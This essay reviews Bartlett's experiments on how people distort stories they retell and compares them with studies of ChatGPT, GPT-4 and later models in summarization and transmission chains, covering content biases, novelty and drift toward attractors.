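# Do language models distort what they retell as people do? Evidence from transcription and summarization

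## What happens to a story when people retell it from memory?

The best-known experiments on how people remember and pass on stories are those of the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who described them in *Remembering* (1932). He had people read a short text and later write it out from memory. Some did this several times over weeks, months or years. Others worked in a chain, each reading only what the previous person had written. In both cases the texts got shorter and more ordinary. People dropped strange details or replaced them with familiar ones, and they added explanations where the original had none.

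Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of the retelling that people used to do. They summarize documents and meetings, draft notes of medical consultations and pass text on to other models, while closely related programs turn speech into writing. All these programs make mistakes, which may be random or may follow the pattern that Bartlett found in people. The difference matters in practice because random mistakes often look wrong, so a careful reader will catch many of them. But when an error replaces something odd with something likely, the result can read better than the original, and nobody has a reason to check it.

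### Bartlett's two methods

Bartlett ran the experiments between 1913 and 1916, and memory became their subject only later. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, traces them to an interest in conventionalization, the process by which a group adapts a foreign story or design to resemble its own. The leading memory research of the time came from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who had memorized lists of meaningless syllables so that knowledge of the world could neither help nor interfere. Bartlett thought this method excluded what was worth studying, which was how people's existing knowledge changes the new material they encounter.

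He saw the same effect even when memory had hardly any time to fade. In an early experiment on perception, he showed people pictures for a fraction of a second and asked what they had seen. One picture included a gate with a nearly illegible notice next to it. Many people said they could read the notice, but they had filled in the words from what they knew about notices beside gates. Four out of five reported a warning to trespassers, and others reported different words with much the same meaning, such as "keep off the grass".

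Bartlett wanted a text for his memory experiments that would not fit what his readers knew. He chose "The War of the Ghosts", from a collection of Native American stories that the anthropologist Franz Boas had published in 1901. In the story, two young men go down to a river to hunt seals, and five men in a canoe ask them to join a war party. One of the two says he has no arrows, and the men answer that there are arrows in the canoe. He then declines because he might die and his relatives do not know where he is. The other goes. During the fight he hears a warrior say that the enemy has hit him, but he feels nothing and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

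The tale does not explain the black thing, or how a man can be fatally wounded and not feel it. Boas and Bartlett had already made the story less strange in their own retellings. Boas smoothed the translation, and Bartlett cut some phrases, including one about blood coming out of the man's anus.

In repeated reproduction, each participant read the story twice at normal speed, wrote it down about fifteen minutes later, and wrote it down again after longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. Serial reproduction worked in much the same way, except that the second participant read the first one's version, the third read the second's, and so on. When language models do the retelling, such a series is usually called a transmission chain. The two methods measure somewhat different things, because only the first person in a chain has read the original. Whatever one person leaves out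 is lost to everyone later in the chain unless someone guesses it. *Bartlett revisited* compared the methods directly, using lists of related words, and found that recall stayed constant when the same people recalled the words repeatedly but fell markedly when the words were passed from person to person.

### Seals, arrows and something black

Strictly accurate versions were rare. The largest changes came in the first reproduction, which set the outline for the later ones. Wagoner describes how participants then kept dropping details and changing the remaining ones into more familiar things. By the second reproduction, more than half of the participants had changed "canoes" to "boats". Those who changed seal hunting to fishing did not notice that they had done so.

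People retelling the tale often left out the young man's excuse that he had no arrows, but they sometimes expanded his excuse about his relatives. According to Schwartz, in *Remembering Bartlett*, men more often than women added details about the relatives that are not in the tale, perhaps because men of that age were about to go to war themselves. A century later, Mercier and Kalampalikis (2019), in *Repeated reproduction*, had pairs of French students recall the tale together, and one student had the young man say "I have people who count on me". The tale doesn't say this. The student had replaced a weaker excuse with a common reason for staying out of a war, that a man's family depends on him. The other student laughed and objected that they did not know that, then partly gave way. In the end, the pair wrote only that one of the two young men backs out.

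The black thing that comes out of the dying man's mouth changed most. In one chain of retellings that Bartlett printed, the first few people made it more solid, writing that it "rushed" from his mouth and then that "a great black thing" flew out. The fourth person wrote that "his soul fled black from his mouth". In the fifth version the soul was no longer black, in the sixth it was a spirit, and by the eighth all that remained was the stock phrase "His spirit left the world". In the last version the man simply dies, with no mention of a spirit. The only large change was from "thing" to "soul", and a thing that flies out of a dying man's mouth already resembles a soul. The fourth person also moved the death from sunrise to sunset. We can't tell from the chain alone whether this was a slip or followed convention, since sunset is a more usual hour for dying in stories.

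We can distinguish three kinds of change. Omission leaves out a detail, such as the arrows. Substitution replaces something unfamiliar with something familiar, such as canoes with boats. Some retellers also add a reason or link that the original lacks, such as the family needing its son at home.

Bartlett explained all three through schemas, which are people's organized knowledge of how things of a certain kind usually go. People use them both to take in new material and to rebuild it later. He used the word "rationalization" for making odd material sensible by adding reasons, links or familiar details. The term here does not refer to making excuses or to the explanations a language model may give for its own answers. One participant, puzzled by the man who is wounded and feels nothing, reported, "Then I saw that Ghosts must be a class, or clan name." This interpretation removed the supernatural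 element, and the story then made sense to the participant. People often gave such an interpretation at first only in their comments on the story, while their written version still followed the original. In later versions, the interpretation replaced the original material. Bartlett compared the process to watching a silent film without its captions and supplying them without realizing it.

Stories gained explanatory links as people retold them, but arguments lost theirs and shrank to a bare statement of conventional opinion. Names and numbers seldom lasted more than a few retellings. Some changes had no obvious direction, such as descriptions turning into their opposites and conclusions reversing. Any theory that retelling always moves toward the familiar has to account for these changes too.

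### Replications and corrections

Later psychologists rightly criticized Bartlett for printing selected examples and few numbers. A reader of *Remembering* can see that a black thing in the story became a soul in a retelling, but cannot tell how many changes went in no particular direction.

Attempts to repeat Bartlett's work had mixed results. In 1967 the psychologists Gauld and Stephenson told participants to write down only what they were sure of, found few errors, and thought this undermined Bartlett's theory. But their participants wrote immediately after hearing the story, and Wagoner points out that the error count ignored omissions and ordinary word substitutions. Bergman and Roediger, in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999), kept closer to Bartlett's procedure, with tests after fifteen minutes, one week and six months. Over time, people remembered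 less, and a growing share of what they remembered was seriously distorted. Strict instructions seemed to help at the first test but made no difference a week later.

In the French replication, Mercier and Kalampalikis divided the tale into 42 statements and counted how many of them eighteen pairs recalled. After fifteen minutes, the pairs recalled 20 percent of the statements accurately and 41 percent in distorted form. A week later, the figures were 12 and 49 percent. The pairs left out 39 percent both times, so the story did not get shorter overall during the week, but more of it was distorted. Most of the distortions were rewordings that kept the sense, and only about one recalled statement in ten had changed in meaning. An earlier experiment with pairs, reported by Wagoner and Gillespie (2014) in *Sociocultural mediators of remembering*, found a different pattern. Accurate statements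 fell from 15 to 10 percent while distorted ones stayed at 41 percent, which looks like plain forgetting.

Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) that neither Bartlett's experiments nor his theory support the discovery textbooks credit him with, that memory is always a reconstruction and therefore unreliable. Bartlett did write that remembering is "hardly ever really exact". But in the same book he described a Swazi herdsman who could give the exact details of past cattle deals, and a woman who recalled two of the proper names from the tale ten years after she first read it.

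Bartlett's theory allows for both accurate and distorted recall. Material that fits a schema should survive more or less intact, while material that does not fit but can be made to is changed. An odd detail that nobody can fit into a schema may also survive, and Bartlett noticed that small, apparently meaningless features often did. Wagoner similarly argues in *The Constructive Mind* that, for Bartlett, construction could lead to accuracy as well as to error. Late in life Bartlett wrote that literal recall was possible but needed "special constricting conditions". Ost and Costall suspect that the textbook version of his work is itself a product of serial reproduction. Bartlett dropped the qualifications from his own summaries, and later authors retold those summaries.

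If this reading is right, a familiar kind of story should survive retelling better than a strange one. A 2022 experiment compared Bartlett's tale with the Vanishing Hitchhiker, an urban legend about a driver who gives a girl a lift and then learns that she died almost two years before. Eighty students formed sixteen chains of five, and every student retold both stories. Half of the chains wrote as if for a police officer and half as if for a friend. The retellings kept an average of 24 percent of the legend's details and 21 percent of the tale's. This small difference depended on the audience, since students who wrote for a friend retold the two stories about equally well. Overall, the stories did not differ significantly in how well their broad themes survived. The audience had a larger effect than the choice of story. Students who wrote for the officer kept about 25 percent of the details,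 compared with 20 percent for those who wrote for a friend, although this advantage had disappeared by the fourth retelling.

The familiar story survived better, but this supports Bartlett less than it seems to, because both stories declined at a similar rate. If chains of retelling make strange material more conventional, the strange story should have lost more at each step. Bartlett had already found a similar problem in his own work, when readers who followed cricket keenly made almost every possible error in retelling a newspaper report of a match. The 2022 experiment also scored only how much of each story survived, so its results don't show what the rest turned into.

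People can also preserve the feeling of a story while getting its facts wrong. For *Emotional Valence of Narratives Is Preserved Across Multiple Retellings* (2020), Breithaupt, Li and Kruschke collected 19,086 retellings from 12,840 people. Retellers precisely preserved how happy or sad a story was, even while much of what made it coherent deteriorated. They also preserved embarrassment, but not disgust or risk. Breithaupt's *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, a separate experiment with 2,389 participants, found that retellers kept a story about as surprising as it had been, even when they dropped or changed the surprising event. The larger study fits poorly with Bartlett's view that retellers make a story more coherent, because the reasons and connections tended to get worse across its chains of retellings.

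### How a language model retells

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word, assigning probabilities to the possible continuations at each step. What it learned in training is the closest thing it has to a schema. Its context window is the text it can take into account at once, which includes the user's instructions, any documents that come with them, and whatever the model has written so far.

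Bartlett's participants no longer had the story in front of them, but a model that summarizes a report usually has the whole text in its context window. The model is more like someone writing with the page open, so the comparison with Bartlett's participants is less direct than it looks. If such a model changes "canoes" to "boats", the cause can hardly be that the original word was no longer available.

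Faithfulness is how closely a retelling agrees with its source, the speech or text that the model retells, whether or not the source is true. A summary that silently corrects a wrong date in a report is therefore unfaithful. A hallucination is content in a retelling that the source does not support, such as the soul that fled from the dying man's mouth. Leaving out the arrows is not a hallucination, but it can still mislead a reader about why the young man stayed behind.

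### Five tests

Calling an error schema-driven is a claim about its cause, and we can rarely tell the cause from a single error, such as the change from sunrise to sunset. The evidence has to be a pattern across many retellings that simpler explanations can't produce. One simpler explanation is random error, where every part of a text has some chance of changing, in no preferred direction. Another is shortening, where the reteller leaves things out but changes nothing else. The table compares both with the pattern Bartlett described.

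| Test | Schema-driven distortion | Random error | Mere shortening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direction | Changes lean toward the typical | Changes go in all directions, and typical details suffer as much as odd ones | Details disappear, and the rest stays as it was |
| 2. Convergence | Different starting texts end alike | Texts wander, each in its own way | Each text ends as a fragment of its own original |
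| 3. Familiarity | Unfamiliar material changes more | Familiar and unfamiliar material change equally | Loss depends on length, whatever the material |
| 4. Gap-filling | Retellers add reasons or details that usually belong there | Additions fit no better than chance | Retellers add nothing |
| 5. Dependence on the reteller | Retellers with different backgrounds distort in different directions | Retellers differ at most in how many errors they make | Retellers differ at most in how much they cut |

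Testing whether retellings drift toward the typical requires an independent measure of what is typical. A reader can always find some sense in which a finished retelling is more conventional than the original, and Bartlett, who judged his own examples, had little protection against this. A study of rumor by the psychologists Allport and Postman (1947), which Wagoner also describes, is a better test. They used a drawing of a subway car in which a white man holds a razor, and had a description of it passed from person to person. In more than half of the experiments, the razor moved to the hand of a Black man. The prejudice existed before the experiment, so the direction of the error was predictable, whereas random error should have put the razor in other people's hands as well.

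An attractor is a state toward which repeated retelling moves texts that began differently. Any two stories will look rather similar if each is cut to one sentence, so better evidence of convergence is that texts come to share content that at least one of them lacked at the start. Bartlett's work offers little of this evidence because so much of it rests on one tale. Convergence does have a theoretical basis. A prior is what a reteller expects before seeing the source, expressed as probabilities. Under certain mathematical conditions, a chain of retellers with the same prior will drift toward it from any starting point.

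The clearest human result on familiarity is probably from the psychologist Paul, who in 1959 compared Bartlett's tale with a version that spelled out the missing links and with a new story about secretaries. Wagoner reports that people reproduced the story about secretaries best, then the version with the links, and the original worst. But any theory would predict that strange texts are harder to remember, so a larger loss is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much stronger if the changes to the strange text also make it more familiar.

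Paul's second version is also relevant to gap-filling, because a story that states its reasons leaves fewer for a reteller to invent. If a reteller does invent a reason, the change can't be mere shortening. To rule out random error as well, the reason must be one people usually give, like the dependent family. Such additions are worth looking for at every link of a chain, not only in the last text, because later retellers may drop an invented reason as easily as an original one.

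How a story changes also depends on who retells it. Bartlett compared chains of English and Indian participants and wrote, in the chapter *Experiments on Remembering*, that "the conventionalised product varies from group to group". The Indian group tended to elaborate more. Wagoner and Gillespie's later experiment is more telling because it produced a change that does not occur in Bartlett's data. Several participants decided that the young man was himself a ghost. The researchers suspected the influence of films such as *The Sixth Sense*, in which the hero turns out to have been dead all along.

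A language model's background is the text and later training it has learned from. To test whether schemas drive its distortions, researchers can give the same source to models with different training and compare both the number and direction of their errors. Many models have learned from much the same text, so they may distort alike even if schemas are the cause, and agreement among them would not settle the question.

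## Do models keep and drop the same content as people?

The most direct way to compare models with people is to have a model retell a story that people have already retold in an experiment, and see what remains in each case. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, did this with material from five earlier experiments and the version of ChatGPT that was public on 9 January 2023. Each of the five had found that people favor a certain kind of content when they pass a text on, a preference researchers call a content bias. The term implies no fault, since a person who repeats a safety warning but forgets the color of the box has a content bias too. Stubbersfield (2022) had reviewed the evidence for human biases toward emotional, social, threatening, stereotype-consistent and counterintuitive content. Acerbi and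 Stubbersfield registered their predictions in advance, and in each case they expected ChatGPT to show the same bias as people.

### Five experiments with ChatGPT

*The sky is falling* (Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, 2017) reports one of the original experiments with people, in which 92 chains of four people passed on a story about a young woman called Sarah who flies to Britain. The story contains eight good events, such as a move to business class, eight bad ones, such as a broken seatbelt, and eight ambiguous ones. In one ambiguous event, Sarah sees a young man "take an old woman's bag", which might be help or theft. Bad events survived better than good ones, and people increasingly turned the ambiguous events into bad ones as the story moved down the chains.

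Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT the same story with the instruction "Please summarize this story making sure to make it shorter", and told it that it could leave things out. They then had it summarize its own summary with the same instruction, and repeated this once more to complete a chain of three steps. They ran five such chains per story and counted how much of the original information each version still contained.

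The experiment on threats instead had ChatGPT read a report about a product and eight statements taken from it, then choose the seven that a friend who wanted to buy the product most needed to know. From those seven it chose six, and so on down to three.

| Content that people favor | Material | Favored detail | Other detail | ChatGPT's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with gender stereotypes | A couple prepares a dinner for the man's employer | She gets her hair done | He vacuums the house | 6 points |
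| Negative | Sarah's flight | Her neighbor has a nasty cold | She finds money on the ground | 12 points |
| Social | A few days in a student's life | She has an affair with her professor | She oversleeps and misses a lecture | 32 points |
| Threat-related | Reports on running shoes, hair dye and acne cream | The shoes can cause sprained ankles | The shoes come in many shapes and sizes | 52 points |
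| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive | Two invented creation myths | Hairs from a man's chin turn into spiders | A homeland lies farther away than the stars | 8 points |

The last column shows the percentage of favored content ChatGPT kept minus the percentage of other content it kept, averaged over the steps. All five differences were statistically significant. In the flight story, the 12-point difference means that each version kept about one more bad event than good events. ChatGPT also resolved most of the ambiguous events negatively, as people had.

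The largest gap comes from the experiment that least resembles retelling. ChatGPT only had to pick sentences, and anyone advising a friend about shoes should mention sprained ankles before the range of sizes. If ChatGPT had kept both warnings in every round, the number of other statements it kept would have fallen from five to one, an average of half the original six, and the gap would have been about 50 points. The actual gap, measured against neutral statements, was 52 points, so ChatGPT must have kept the warnings almost every time. That is sensible when advising a friend, but it is only weak evidence of what happens to a story.

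The social gap is also hard to interpret because Acerbi and Stubbersfield joined texts that were separate in the original human study. There, the student's affair, her missed lecture, her search for a swimming pool and the local weather each had their own chains. ChatGPT had to fit all four into one short summary. People had kept gossip and everyday social contact equally well, while ChatGPT clearly favored the gossip. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the model had a stronger bias toward emotional material. But the affair leads to a pregnancy and the end of the professor's marriage, and it is the only one of the four parts that looks like the point of the combined story. A good summary would favor it whatever the writer's biases.

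The gap for the creation myths is between three kinds of content combined and everything else, so it can't show how well models kept the counterintuitive details alone. The comparison group also included information about survival. In the original human study, *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021), Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues found that people remember such information well too.

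### Stereotypes and other kinds of bias

Of the five experiments, only the dinner party tests Bartlett's idea directly, because a stereotype is a schema about people. A preference for gossip or danger favors interesting content, which is often unusual. So a model could share most human content biases without making what it retells more typical. The stereotype gap was also the smallest of the five.

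People and ChatGPT differed in when they began to favor details that fit a stereotype. The dinner party story comes from Kashima (2000), *Maintaining cultural stereotypes in the serial reproduction of narratives*, an experiment with chains of five people. Earlier research had found that individuals often remember details that contradict a stereotype better than details that fit it. People in the first steps of Kashima's chains also kept more of the contradicting details, but over the whole chain more of the fitting details survived. ChatGPT's chains kept more of the fitting details from the first step.

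Later work with people suggests why the surprising details fade. Kashima, Lyons and Clark (2013), in *The maintenance of cultural stereotypes in the conversational retelling of narratives*, had people pass stories on in conversation. Details that contradicted a stereotype sometimes drew more attention, but this did not make people more likely to pass them on. People apparently notice that the man is vacuuming, and may talk about it, but leave it out when they retell the story. ChatGPT's summaries show no early stage in which surprising details have an advantage.

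Acerbi and Stubbersfield argue that these biases may have evolved in people, since those who ignored threats and gossip would have fared worse. A model, they argue, can only have picked them up from its training text, which people with the same biases wrote and passed on. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, go further and conclude that the biases psychologists find in the laboratory are also present in human culture at large.

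This is plausible, but the experiments can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the story. A summary has to keep what the plot needs, and the plot of the dinner party may need more of the stereotyped details. Swapping the names of the man and the woman throughout would test this, because it would reverse every stereotype but leave the plot the same. If ChatGPT then kept the other set of details, the plot could not be the reason. *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) used similarly matched stories with people. Two versions of a story about a hospital outbreak differed only in whether the infection spread through contaminated feces or through touch.

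The five chains are also five runs of one model on one text, so they can show that ChatGPT reliably treats this story in this way, but not how it treats stereotypes in general. Human biases vary with the material too. When Kashima and Kostopoulos (2004), in *Cultural dynamics of stereotyping*, had people pass on a story about their own group, the negative information quickly dropped out, the reverse of what happened in the story of Sarah's flight. Even if ChatGPT matches people in favoring bad news about an airline journey, it may not match them on other material.

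### Why would a strange detail survive?

Participants in a study by Berl and colleagues remembered biologically impossible details well, although Bartlett held that retellers lose or alter what is strange. In "Muki", one of the study's two myths, hairs from a man's chin become spiders, and when his child pulls all the legs off one, it turns into a snake.

Participants heard a recording of the myth once, played a memory game with symbols for about five minutes, and then told the story aloud. The researchers counted an impossible detail as remembered only if it was still impossible in the retelling. A participant who said only that spiders crawled out of the clay would have got no credit for the hairs. So retellings that made the myth more ordinary can't explain the result.

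I think the main explanation is that "strange" covers two different things.

Readers can understand a hair becoming a spider, although it can't happen in reality. But they can't tell what the black thing in Bartlett's tale is or why it comes out of the man's mouth, and Bartlett's participants replaced details of this sort. People also expect transformations in a creation myth, so the spiders fit the schema for the genre. The plot depends on the spiders too, because all the other animals in the myth come from them.

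Psychology's theory of minimal counterintuitiveness also holds that a story is easier to remember when it has a few impossible elements among many ordinary ones, but a story that puzzles readers throughout would not benefit.

The number of retellings may also matter. Berl and colleagues asked for one retelling after a few minutes, and ChatGPT's chains ended after three steps. In the chain that Bartlett printed, the black thing did not become a soul until the fourth retelling. A strange detail could therefore be retained well in the shorter experiments and still disappear in a longer chain.

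### How much does each reteller rebuild?

Counting the details that survive a retelling misses what the reteller adds. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) measured both surviving and added content in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. They used 116 short stories from an earlier study, in which people had written the stories and 348 others had retold them in chains of three. They then gave the same stories to ChatGPT, using a different account for each retelling so that it had no access to earlier versions. People and ChatGPT received the same instructions, which were to remember the story and tell it to another person "in your own words".

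The researchers measured change with WordNet, a database that groups words by concept, so "car" and "automobile" count as the same one. For each retelling, they calculated the share of the previous version's concepts that survived and the share of the retelling's own concepts that were new. In the human retellings, about 55 to 60 percent of the concepts were new at every step. ChatGPT shortened the story sharply the first time, more than people did, and after that mostly replaced words with synonyms. The pattern was similar when they instead counted dictionary forms of words, or broader categories such as "fruit" for "apple".

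Someone who writes "very sick" where the story had "health issues" may add a new concept by this count without changing what happened. Most distortions in the French replication of Bartlett's work were rewordings of this kind. So the figure does not mean that people made up more than half of each story.

People did make up some details. One story describes a lonely old man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild. He likes to talk politics with the neighbors, who aren't interested. By the second human retelling, the grandchild is ill, and the wife prefers to be away because she and her husband argue about politics. Both changes are examples of gap-filling, because they supply a reason for her absence, which the original hardly explains.

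The quarrel probably came from the first retelling, which said in broken English that someone was interested in political views and that the man did not like them. The next person had to make sense of this, and a disagreement between husband and wife was a reasonable guess. Some of what the study counts as human creativity may therefore be people repairing careless writing. The retellers were paid online workers who only had to write 60 characters and spend 30 seconds on the task.

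ChatGPT's three versions of this story are nearly identical, but they contain an error of their own. In all three, the neighbors decline to talk because of work, whereas in the original, work is an excuse and they simply aren't interested. The first summary left out their lack of interest, so the excuse reads as a fact. The later versions could not correct this because the second was written from the first summary alone. ChatGPT added no new event, but a reader would misunderstand how the neighbors felt about the man.

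People used words that speakers learn at about the same age as those in the original, while ChatGPT used words that they learn later. ChatGPT's wording became more like that of a written summary, which may well be typical for a model trained on so much edited prose. Bartlett, by contrast, saw plainer words replace less familiar ones, as when "canoes" became "boats". People also used about twice as many negations as ChatGPT. Readers rated both groups' retellings about as happy or sad as the originals.

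Acerbi and Stubbersfield found that ChatGPT resembles people, and Breithaupt and colleagues found that it does not. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. A person could rewrite most of the story about Sarah's flight but keep the broken seatbelt and drop the move to business class. That retelling would score high on novelty and show a negative bias. ChatGPT could make the same selection in its first summary and then repeat itself, so its later summaries would show the same bias but little novelty.

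Both studies also found that ChatGPT made most of its changes in the first step, although only one asked it for a summary. The instruction to summarize therefore can't be the whole reason why ChatGPT condensed once and then stopped.

### Remembering a text and having it in view

Neither study gave people and ChatGPT the same task, even where the instructions matched word for word. People wrote from memory, while ChatGPT had the story in its context window throughout. An instruction to "remember" has little effect on a program that can still read the text. (What models do when the source is absent is a separate question.)

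This difference could explain much of the contrast in novelty. At each step, people must rebuild or leave out the sentences they have forgotten. A model that receives a short, tidy summary has no gaps to fill and little left to cut. There is no comparison group of people who wrote their version with the story in front of them. If such a group also condensed the story once and then changed little, the task would explain the stability of ChatGPT's chains.

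Acerbi provides some indirect evidence on how much memory matters. In the first of two experiments, 1,080 people in chains of three rewrote short stories from memory. Stories with a negative or threatening detail survived better than neutral versions, but a disgusting detail made no difference. In the second experiment, another 1,200 people read the same stories and decided only whether they would share them online. Negative versions still had an advantage, but threatening ones did not. Acerbi suggests that content biases are stronger when people have to remember and reproduce a story.

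If this is right, a summarizer with the text in view should show weaker biases than someone working from memory. ChatGPT still showed clear biases, so memory can't be their only source. But pressing a share button also differs from summarizing, because it passes on the whole story and a summarizer has to decide what to leave out.

A model can copy inaccurately even with the original in view. In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-4 copy seven-by-seven grids of red and white squares. People looked at a grid for five seconds and then reproduced it from memory. GPT-4 saw the grid as an image and was told to write it out as ones and zeros as accurately as possible. There were 100 chains of ten successive copies for people and 100 for GPT-4. GPT-4 changed more squares per copy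 than people did, although people had the harder task.

In another set of chains, the retellers alternated between describing a grid in words and drawing one from a description. Adding descriptions made people's grids simpler, and checkerboards, stripes and squares were common among them. Because a chain drifts toward what its members expect, this change suggests that people have different expectations about patterns they see and patterns they read about. The descriptions had a smaller effect on GPT-4's grids, which were already easy to put into words. Kumar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 relied on something close to language even when it only had to copy a picture.

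GPT-4 may have made some of its changes by misreading the image. Its grids were more complex than people's on average, as random errors would make them. But the most common patterns also recurred more often in its chains than in the human ones, which random errors would not cause. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that the model's errors tended toward particular patterns. It doesn't show whether a model would treat the words of a story in the same way, since copying text is much easier for a language model than reading a grid from a picture.

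### Stories without a source, and newer models

Asking a model for a story without giving it a source is another way to learn what it tends to produce. For *Which India Survives Translation?*, Rathore (2026) asked Claude Sonnet and Gemini for 54 stories from three Indian traditions: the Rajasthani epic of Pabuji, classical Tamil Sangam poetry and Bengali folk tales. A program then converted each story into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared it with translated texts from the three traditions. On this measure, where 1 is the closest possible match, the stories scored between 0.55 and 0.66 against their own tradition and between 0.41 and 0.56 against the others. The models' stories for different traditions also resembled one another, scoring between 0.52 and 0.66.

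Rathore calls this partial homogenization. The models kept the traditions apart to some extent, but their stories had much in common. Some of the resemblance must come from the requests, which all asked for a story of 150 to 200 words. Rathore acknowledges that names can also raise the scores, because a story that mentions Pabuji will match texts about Pabuji even if it is told in a very different style. Requests in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali led to lower scores than requests in English, but the reference texts were English translations, which puts the regional languages at a disadvantage.

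Such results show at most which way a model might lean when retelling a source that leaves something open. A model that writes a generic Bengali tale when asked for one may still summarize a real Bengali tale accurately. Testing this would require giving the model a real tale and checking whether it drops details specific to the tradition sooner than other details.

The direct comparisons with people are out of date, since they tested ChatGPT as it was in 2023 and an early version of GPT-4 that could read images. Acerbi and Stubbersfield expected the biases to persist in later models because the training text would be similar, but no one seems to have repeated their five experiments with a model from 2025 or 2026.

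The closest recent work, *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), passed texts through chains of 100 retellings by Gemini 3.0 Flash. About 9 of 26 details survived from an invented news article about a plan to renovate libraries. Names and places lasted better than percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt, and in a separate experiment emotional language became weaker. This does not look like the preference for bad news and threats that ChatGPT showed in 2023. But the material was different, and so was the instruction, which asked for "the important parts". The 2026 study also had no human retellers, so it can't show whether newer models have become less like people or whether a news article brings out different preferences than a story about a flight.

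## Where does a text end up after many model retellings?

A change too small to notice in one retelling can become large if every model in a chain makes it again. Copies of the same text drift apart when the changes have no consistent direction, but texts that began differently grow alike when the changes lean one way. The three-step chains in which ChatGPT favored bad news and gossip were too short to show which of these happens, but more recent experiments have run for 15 to 500 steps.

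### Why a chain could forget how it began

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, trace the theory of such chains to a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish about Bayesian learners. These learners combine what they observe with what they expected beforehand, called their prior, and give more weight to whichever is more reliable. The proof shows that if every learner in a chain does this and all share the same prior, the chain ends up reproducing that prior, whatever the first learner saw. Xu and Griffiths later applied the argument to serial reproduction, where each person observes only a noisy memory of the previous version.

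Suppose a story says that a man waited 60 minutes for a bus. The retellers expect such waits to last about 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, and their memory of the number has a standard deviation of 5. Bayes' rule then gives the weight that each reteller should put on memory:

weight = 10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8

The first reteller's best guess averages 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20, or 52 minutes. The next two guesses average about 46 and 40 minutes. The average falls to 24 minutes after ten retellings and 20.5 after twenty. If another version of the story began with a wait of 5 minutes, its average would rise to 18.4 after ten retellings and 19.8 after twenty, less than a minute from the first version's average even though the two started 55 minutes apart.

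These are averages over many chains. The number in any single chain keeps changing because each reteller's memory adds new noise. If retellers choose a number at random, in proportion to how probable each number seems, late versions will have the same distribution as the prior, centered on 20 minutes. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) likens this process to Gibbs sampling, a standard way for computers to draw from a probability distribution. If retellers always write down their single best guess, the numbers still center on 20, but their standard deviation is about 7 minutes rather than 10.

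A worse memory makes the chain reach its endpoint faster but does not change the endpoint. If the retellers' memory errors had a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the average would fall to 25 minutes after three retellings. With a standard deviation of only 0.3 minutes, the average would still be about 57 minutes after a hundred retellings.

This last case is the closest to a language model, which usually has the previous version in its context window. A model that copies the number puts almost all the weight on the source and very little on its prior. So the theory predicts strong drift in a chain of models only if something reduces the weight on the source, such as an instruction to shorten the text or write something new.

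The prediction has held up with people. Guo and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which each participant learned how two quantities were related from the previous participant's answers. Within four generations the chains arrived at a rising straight line, whatever relation the first participant had seen. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) recounts how researchers have since used chains to identify people's priors, for example about faces and color names. *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains* (2022) applied the method to an early language model, and *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applied it to later ones. The latter paper also warns that neural networks are still far from ideal Bayesian learners. The proof therefore can't guarantee where a chain of models will end.

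### Measuring the pull of an attractor

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured drift without assuming that models have priors. They scored a property of each text, such as its length, before the chain began and again after 50 retellings. Then they fitted a straight line to the results:

final = I + s × initial

The slope, s, is the share of an initial difference between two texts that remains at the end. The intercept, I, is the final value the line predicts for a text that started at zero. The attractor is the value a chain would leave unchanged, so it satisfies x = I + s × x, which gives x = I / (1 − s). Perez and colleagues define its strength as 1 − s.

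For example, suppose the property is reading difficulty, measured in years of schooling, and the fitted line is final = 9 + 0.4 × initial. The attractor is then 9 / 0.6, or 15 years, and its strength is 0.6. A text that starts at 5 years ends the chain at 11, and one that starts at 25 ends at 19. A second chain of the same length would take them to 13.4 and 16.6, because each chain removes 60 percent of the remaining distance to the attractor. All texts would reach the same value after one chain if the strength were 1, and the differences between them would stay the same if it were 0.

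In the bus example, the same calculation over ten retellings gives a slope of about 0.11 and an attractor of 20 minutes, the center of the prior. The two accounts therefore agree when the retellers are Bayesian. Perez and colleagues still avoid the word "prior" because they think it may be wrong to assume that models have priors in the way people do. The word "attractor" describes where texts go without assuming that a prior is the cause.

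Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property, but this is limited evidence of drift. Random noise in the scores also flattens a fitted line, so the slope can fall below 1 even if the texts have not drifted. As a check, they estimated the attractors from the first ten steps, compared the predictions with the texts after fifty, and judged by eye that the two matched well. A straight line also allows only one attractor, but in chains of Llama 3 models, the positivity scores gathered around two values.

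The experiment used six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Each received 20 texts written by people and was told at every step to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. Five runs of each combination made 1,800 chains.

Attraction was strongest when models continued the text and weakest when they rephrased it. The Bayesian account predicts this, since a model that continues a story has much more freedom than one that must keep its meaning. The strongest attractors in the study therefore provide little evidence about retelling, because rephrasing is the only task that resembles what Bartlett asked people to do. In the rephrasing chains, texts largely stayed as positive or negative as they had been.

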